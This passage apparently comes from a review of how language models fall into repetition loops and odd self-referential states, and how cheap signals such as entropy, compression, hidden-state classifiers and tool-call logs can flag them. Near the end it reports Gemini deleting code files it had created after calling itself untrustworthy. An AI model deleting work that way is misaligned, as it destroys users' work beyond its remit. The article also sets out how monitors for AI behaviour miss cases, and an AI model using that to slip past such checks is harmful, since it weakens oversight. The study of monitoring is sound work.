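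Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran a partial control. Spiritual conversations made several models refuse harmful requests more often afterwards, but a conversation about arithmetic also had this effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash. This suggests that the spiritual content wasn't necessary for the effect on safety, though it provides little evidence about what produces the spiritual state.

To separate the two factors, an experiment could have copies of a model discuss either themselves or an unrelated topic, such as bridge construction, and replace one copy with prewritten messages in half of the conversations. If self-reference has its own effect, the conversations about the model should settle sooner or more firmly than those about bridges, even with prewritten messages. None of these studies made the full comparison.

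A test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview partly approximates a model responding to its own text. The user repeatedly wrote only "hi", so the model supplied nearly all the substance of the conversation. After about seven confused replies, Mythos Preview began writing stories, fun facts or newsletters. These grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, and eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis or another "hi". The escalation and collapse occurred without a second copy of the model or a question about its nature, although the stories often touched on loneliness and a wish to be heard.

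## Whether these failures can serve as cheap warning signals

Anyone who runs a language model at scale pays for every token, so it helps to catch a loop after 500 tokens instead of 30,000. Several signals that take little compute can do this. There is much less evidence that loops or odd internal states also warn of other problems, such as a wrong answer or an agent that has stopped following its instructions, and some of it suggests they don't.

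How easy a warning signal is to obtain depends largely on one's access to the model. Anyone can read the output text. Some commercial services also return output probabilities, often only for the few most likely tokens. Reading hidden states, attention or neuron activations requires running the model oneself.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Failure it covers | What sets it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
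| Repeated token pattern | Text | A few comparisons per token | Exact loops | Rows of zeros, tables, choruses |
| Compression ratio | Text | Compressing a stretch of text | Exact and nearly exact repetition | Code, lists, quoted text |
| Repeated tool calls | An agent's log | Comparing calls and results | Stuck agents | Waiting for a slow job |
| Little change between versions | Text and a small embedding model | One embedding per version | Stalled self-revision | An answer that was already right |
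| Entropy or largest logit | Output probabilities | Almost nothing | Loops (low entropy), some glitch tokens (high entropy) | Boilerplate or open-ended writing |
| Loop classifier | Hidden states | One weighted sum per sentence, plus training for each model | Exact and reworded loops | Careful rechecking |
| Attention mass on the evidence | Attention of selected heads | One pass through the model | Missed facts in long inputs | A second statement of the same fact |
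| Sink-neuron activity | One or two neurons | Almost nothing | Long runs of one word | Punctuation that normally acts as a sink |
| Vocabulary scan | Weights | One scan per model | Glitch tokens | Rare tokens that the model can still repeat |

Many entries in the last column are inferences from how the signal works, because researchers have measured false alarms for only a few of these signals. The sink-neuron alarm is hypothetical, since Yona and colleagues altered those neurons to test an explanation rather than to build a detector.

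### Signals in the text alone

vLLM, a program for serving language models, has an optional check for exact repetition. The operator sets a maximum pattern length and a number of repeats, and generation ends when a pattern has occurred that many times. With patterns of up to 20 tokens and three repeats, this would have stopped Gemini's "I am a disgrace" after the third copy instead of the 86th. It would probably also stop a model that was drawing a row of dashes in a table.

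A higher repeat count prevents most such mistakes, but not all. In the forum thread *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that its loop detector cut off an internet address written in binary. The address has 128 digits, including a long run of zeros, so the correct output looked like a loop.

One coding agent avoids this by turning off its text check inside code blocks. But loops seem to be most common in text with a regular layout. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) compared prompts that ask for prose with prompts that ask for structured output. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose responses and 21% of its structured ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. A check that skips structured text would therefore miss many of the cases that matter most.

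Chen and Wang mainly study DRY, a popular repetition penalty. We can think of a penalty as a detector that acts on every alarm by making the next repeated token less likely. DRY looks for the longest earlier passage that matches the latest tokens. If the match has $M$ tokens, with $M$ at least 2, DRY lowers the logit of the token that would extend it by

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

DRY lowers the logit by 4.3 for a match of five tokens and by 70 for a match of ten, which is enough to end almost any loop. But to protect formatting, a match can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. In a loop with at most six tokens between such marks, the match never exceeds five tokens, so the penalty never exceeds 4.3, however long the loop runs. In the tests of free generation, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between marks.

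DRY also has false alarms. Its match-length rule lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, presumably because a correct derivation often has to repeat a long expression.

The proposed fix counts repeats instead of measuring their length. It checks how often the last 24 tokens have already appeared with the same next token, ignoring line breaks and other marks. When this count replaced the match-length rule, accuracy stayed at the level of ordinary sampling, and only 1 of 1,800 structured responses ran to the length limit, compared with 150 under DRY. However, lists contained fewer new items. For exact loops, the number of copies seems to be a better signal than the length of the match.

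Compression gives a looser measure of repetition. A compression program replaces repeated passages with short references, so a repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size.

One reader of the February 2026 self-conversation experiments computed this ratio for each model's saved conversations. Arcee's Trinity Large had the highest, at 57, and the OLMo versions ranged from about 15 to 57. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had ratios of only 11 to 12, even though GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and the copies of Opus exchanged empty messages. The ratio detects word-for-word repetition, but not a model stuck on one kind of response.

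These compression ratios also depend on how the experimenters saved the conversations. English prose usually compresses three- or fourfold, and so did conversations between two different models. Self-conversations had ratios of about ten even when the models hardly repeated themselves, so those files probably stored some text more than once. The ratios for four files from one OLMo version ranged from 17 to 54. A warning signal based on compression would therefore need a baseline from texts of the same format and length.

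When a model revises its own answer repeatedly, the natural signal is how little the answer changes. DeVilling proposes a Mirror Loop detector that compares successive versions using embeddings, here vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. It raises an alarm when two conditions hold:

- The average distance between successive versions, over three rounds, is below about 0.05.
- Fewer than about 5% of the three-word sequences are new compared with all earlier versions.

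This should also catch a model that alternates between two paraphrases, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Each version differs from the one before it, but the meaning barely changes and the wording repeats earlier text.

DeVilling predicted that at least 85% of the alarms would be right and that the detector would catch at least 80% of the loops. The paper describes a plan to check these predictions on 50 hand-labelled sequences, and the thresholds are also provisional. The detector cannot tell a stuck model from one that has finished.

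For agents, the useful text to monitor is often the log of tool calls. The documentation of OpenClaw, an agent program, describes a detector that warns when an agent repeats a call with the same settings. It blocks the call after 20 repeats with identical results, or after 10 calls to a tool that doesn't exist. Comparing the results is sensible because an agent waiting for a download has to request its status repeatedly.

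Such a detector would miss some of the agent failures in Vending-Bench and AutoVend. When o3-mini spent 1,300 messages describing tool calls in ordinary text, it made no actual calls for the detector to count. GLM-5.3-Flash made the same four mistaken requests twice, five days apart, which is far below any of these thresholds.

### Signals in the output probabilities

The program has to compute the output probabilities anyway, so monitoring them takes little extra computation. Their entropy falls towards zero when a model is stuck in a loop, but it also falls when the model quotes a famous speech or writes the standard opening of a web page. A low-entropy alarm should therefore trigger only after the entropy has stayed low for some time.

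*Nougat* (2023), which describes a model for transcribing academic papers, gives an early example of such an alarm. The model sometimes alternated between two sentences with a few words changed, so searching for exact repeats wasn't enough. The researchers instead tracked a signal based on the largest logit at each step, and treated the text as a loop if the signal fell below a threshold and stayed there. During generation, they applied this rule to the last 200 tokens with half the threshold, then checked the whole text again at the end.

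Probabilities can also show whether a loop can still end. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only candidate, so the model always chooses it. If every token in a ten-token loop has a probability of exactly 0.9, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 completes another round 35% of the time, while nucleus sampling always does. Chen and Wang call such a loop locked. When they fed models up to 200 copies of a passage, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked through the last ten copies under nucleus sampling, and none were under ordinary sampling.

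A monitor could use this after a text check has found a possible loop. It would look up the probabilities of the tokens in the latest round and multiply the chances that the sampler chooses each of them again. If the product is well below one, the model may soon leave the loop by itself, and the operator can wait. The product wouldn't show whether the repetition is wrong, because the zeros in the binary address might well have been locked too until the address ended.

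### Predicting a loop before it starts

Duan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the average hidden state of each sentence in two reasoning models. The classifiers separated loops of whole sentences from normal text almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen looping example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. But once the text starts repeating, a search for repeated sentences would also find most of these loops, without access to the model.

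Hidden states would be more useful if they gave a warning before the first exact repeat. Duan and colleagues tested this with a classifier that gives each sentence $i$ a linear score:

$$x_i = w^\top h_i + b$$

Here $h_i$ is the sentence's average hidden state in the last layer, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. A score above zero means that the sentence resembles text from a loop. Single sentences often score high by chance, so the detector adds up the evidence with a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

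$$S_i = \max\big(0,\; S_{i-1} + (x_i - r)\big)$$

The reference value $r$ is the average score in normal text. Sentences that score above $r$ raise the sum, and those that score below $r$ lower it, but never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum has stayed above a threshold $h$ for $p$ sentences in a row.

Suppose that $r = -2$, $h = 6$ and $p = 3$:

| Sentence | Score $x_i$ | $x_i - r$ | Sum $S_i$ | Sentences in a row above 6 |
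|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 3 (alarm) |

The second sentence already counts as evidence, even though its score is negative and the classifier alone would label it normal. The detector can therefore respond to a slow shift that isn't obvious in any single sentence.

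Duan and colleagues set the threshold to 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum observed in normal runs, and required it to stay exceeded for three to five sentences. They tuned both settings for each model. The test used greedy decoding on LoopBench, their benchmark of tasks that tend to cause loops, with equal numbers of looping and normal runs. These are the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Loops caught in advance | False alarms | Average notice (tokens) | False alarms without the persistence rule |
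|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 | 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 | 62% |

Across all eight, the detector caught 64% to 76% of the loops, with 24% to 34% false alarms and roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens of warning. Loops can therefore be detected before the first exact repeat, but far less reliably than once they are under way, when detection is nearly perfect.

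The measured false-alarm rate of 24% to 34% is higher than the formula implies. Calibration used 50 normal runs per model. If the threshold is above the highest sum in all 50, another normal run of the same kind should exceed it at most about 2% of the time. The gap suggests that the normal test runs differed from the calibration runs, perhaps in length. Scores in normal text balance out around $r$ only on average, so the sum tends to reach higher values in longer runs.

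It is also unclear how much the hidden states contribute. Words such as "Wait" and "But" become more frequent before these loops, so a detector that counted them might do nearly as well. The paper's main comparison is with the same detector without the persistence rule, which doesn't test this.

Acting early brought only a modest benefit. When the researchers waited until a loop had begun to insert their instruction to conclude, 80% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B runs finished their chain of thought within 4,000 tokens. Inserting it at the early alarm raised that share to 88%, and raised the share for the Llama-based 8B model from 70% to 74%. With about 50 loops per model, these gains amount to four and two extra runs, respectively. An operator who waited for the loop could get most of the benefit and avoid the false alarms.

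### How many alarms are right

Half of the runs in that test were loops, which is much more than in normal use. If a share $b$ of all runs loop, and the detector catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

With 75% of loops caught and 28% false alarms, 10,000 runs would give these results:

| Runs that loop | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
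|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,000 | 1,680 | 64% |
| 5% | 375 | 2,660 | 12% |
| 1% | 75 | 2,772 | 3% |

Both of the higher rates are realistic for some model and task. At temperature 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into sentence loops on 45% of LoopBench tasks but on only 6% of a sample of graduate-level exam questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't loop on any of the exam questions, so practically every alarm for those models on such questions would be false. The detector might have fewer false alarms on ordinary questions than on LoopBench, but Duan and colleagues didn't measure this.

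If 5% of runs loop, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the alarms to be right. If 1% of runs loop, it would have to fall below 0.8%. Whether an operator needs a rate this low depends on what happens after an alarm. Ending every flagged run would be a bad idea, but running a second, slower check on each one might be fine.

### Cutting off a loop and trying again

A system can tolerate false alarms if it gives the model another chance to answer. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. A linear classifier reads the hidden state only at the blank line after each paragraph and estimates whether the paragraph is redundant. After two redundant paragraphs in a row, or five if they are very short, the system cuts off the text. It then adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and lets the model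 continue up to a limit, usually 4,000 tokens.

To train the classifier, Xie and colleagues collected each model's answers to 1,000 questions. They used a separate embedding model to find paragraphs that nearly matched an earlier one, located the point where several such paragraphs came in a row, and labelled everything after it as redundant. Comparing every new paragraph with all the earlier ones would be too slow during generation, so they use the classifier instead, which adds at most about 0.4% to the running time.

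The savings are large under greedy decoding and much smaller at the temperature that people normally use:

| Model | MATH-500, temperature 0 | MATH-500, temperature 0.6 | GPQA, temperature 0 | GPQA, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48% | 9% | 57% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31% | 11% | 54% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34% | 7% | 39% | 6% |

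MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Across all the benchmarks, the savings at temperature 0.6 ranged from about 1% to 27%. Accuracy changed little, by between −2.5 and +1.2 percentage points.

Letting the model continue after an interruption is essential. At temperature 0.6, the 7B model solved 89.76% of a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 78.24% when the system cut off flagged runs without letting the model continue, and rose back to 89.69% when the model could continue. The detector must therefore have interrupted some runs that would have ended in a right answer, and these made up at least 11.5% of all runs. Some of them may have already found the answer and been repeating it.

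The classifier also did worse on hard problems at the higher temperature. Its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in most tests of the 7B model, but only 0.80 on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6. This may be partly because the labels treat everything after a supposed point of no return as redundant. On that benchmark, only 14% of the paragraphs after that point nearly matched an earlier one, compared with 82% at temperature zero, so many runs at the higher temperature evidently went on to write something new.

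Xie and colleagues describe models trapped in a loop as "self-aware", but the classifier shows only that the hidden states contain information about the repetition. That is expected, since the repeated text is in the input. In one example, a paragraph complaining that a sum came to 9,997 scored almost zero. A similar complaint 46 paragraphs later still scored only 0.00004, and the score had reached 1.000 by paragraph 430. The score seems to track the number of repetitions more than any recognition by the model that it is stuck.

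### Scanning a vocabulary once

All of these detectors have to run during every response, and most have to produce a result while the user is waiting. A vocabulary scan can instead be done before anyone uses the model. Land and Bartolo's indicator uses the model's weights to rank all tokens by how suspicious they are, and an operator can then test the highest-ranked ones.

A low hit rate is acceptable because a few prompts are enough to check each token the indicator flags. For one OLMo model, only 178 of the 993 flagged tokens proved to be glitch tokens, so 82% were false alarms. These take some computing time to check but never affect a user. After the check, the program needs only a list of the confirmed glitch tokens to protect users. If one appears in the input, the program can split it into shorter, familiar tokens.

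The scan covers nothing else, and each model needs its own scan, even if it shares a vocabulary with another model. There is no equivalent list for loops, because a loop depends on the whole text rather than on a fixed set of inputs.

### Whether an alarm predicts a wrong answer

A reasoning run that does not finish within its token limit usually gives a wrong answer. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning in 56.5% of runs, and 96.5% of those runs gave the right answer. Of the unfinished runs, 11.5% did.

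Difficulty explains only part of this gap. On the easiest third of the problems, finished runs were right 95.5% of the time and unfinished ones 18.2%. On 30 problems from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training, all 11 finished runs were right and all 19 unfinished runs were wrong.

This result is weaker than it appears, because a run that hits the limit before it gives an answer nearly always counts as wrong. The signal doesn't reveal hidden errors in otherwise normal responses. Some unfinished runs might have reached the right answer with a higher limit.

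Still, predicting these runs early would save a lot of computation. The paper puts the possible saving at 43.5%, the share of runs that don't finish. But since finished runs averaged about 4,100 tokens, the unfinished ones used about 65% of all the tokens.

Oladri and colleagues tried to predict these failures after 50 to 300 tokens. A linear probe on the hidden states had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.62, and a classifier that used only entropy, repeated phrases and the token count had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.60. The probe had the higher AUC at eight of nine points in the text, but the overall difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.063$).

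Even these low scores may overstate the probe's performance. Whenever an AUC came out below 0.5, the researchers replaced it with 1 minus that value, so even a useless probe would score above 0.5 on average. If they did this separately for each test group of 40 runs, random guessing would average about 0.58. However, the probe had to learn 3,584 weights from about 160 runs, so a larger sample might reveal a better signal. Even so, the paper's conclusion that the model encodes the outcome "well before it becomes externally observable" goes further than its results.

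The two attempts at prediction are compatible. Duan and colleagues found a warning in the last one or two thousand tokens before a loop, when the model was already going over the same ideas. Oladri and colleagues looked near the start of the response, where a run that eventually fails may not yet differ from one that doesn't.

Attention mass on the evidence comes closer to predicting a wrong answer in text that reads normally. In Liu's retrieval task, it predicted how much probability the right answer lost far better than text length did. Liu suggests using it as a diagnostic for any open model, since it takes only a single pass.

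Attention mass on the evidence is of limited use as an everyday alarm because one has to know where the evidence is. Someone who already knows which clause of a contract contains the notice period can just read the clause. The measure would be more useful in a system that cites its sources, where low attention mass on the cited passage might show that the answer came from somewhere else. Liu's task doesn't test this, and attention mass predicted little when the text contained no contradictory statements.

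The absence of an alarm from a repetition monitor is weak evidence that a response is fine. After being trained to stop looping, Qwen3.5-4B produced no detectable loops but still often ran to the length limit. Confident factual errors also tend to come in fluent text without repetition, so a repetition monitor would not flag them.

### Drift and misbehaviour

Evidence that degenerate output warns of harmful behaviour is mostly anecdotal. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a failure* describes a user's screenshot from June 2025, in which Gemini wrote that it had made so many mistakes that it could no longer be trusted, and then deleted the code files it had created. The strange text came before the damage, as a warning would have to. But people post such screenshots because they are unusual, and nobody counted how often Gemini wrote similar things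 and then carried on working normally.

The spiritual conversations between copies of Claude give no clear warning of harm either. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude sometimes entered a similar spiritual state after starting on a harmful task, which may have interrupted the misbehaviour. Several of the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested refused harmful requests more often after such conversations. An alarm for mystical language would detect that a conversation had lost its purpose, but the model might be less likely to give harmful help at that point than before.

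A better candidate is a model's position on the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues measured from hidden states. Their method for keeping models near the assistant end reduced harmful responses, which links the position causally to at least one kind of misbehaviour. Computing this position takes only a weighted sum for each token. But requests for a literary voice and emotional conversations also move a model away from the assistant end, so an alarm based on it would flag many harmless conversations.

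A model's responses to glitch tokens can help identify its base model, but this has nothing to do with misbehaviour.

A useful experiment on agents would record several of these signals in a large set of runs and have people label the runs in which the agent broke an instruction, hid a mistake or damaged something. The signals would have to predict those labels better than run length does, since longer runs give an agent more chances both to loop and to misbehave. The published tests of loop detectors don't include such labels. Even signals that passed this test might raise too many false alarms to be practical. If one run in a thousand involves serious misbehaviour, a detector that catches 75% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would be wrong in 93% of its alarms.
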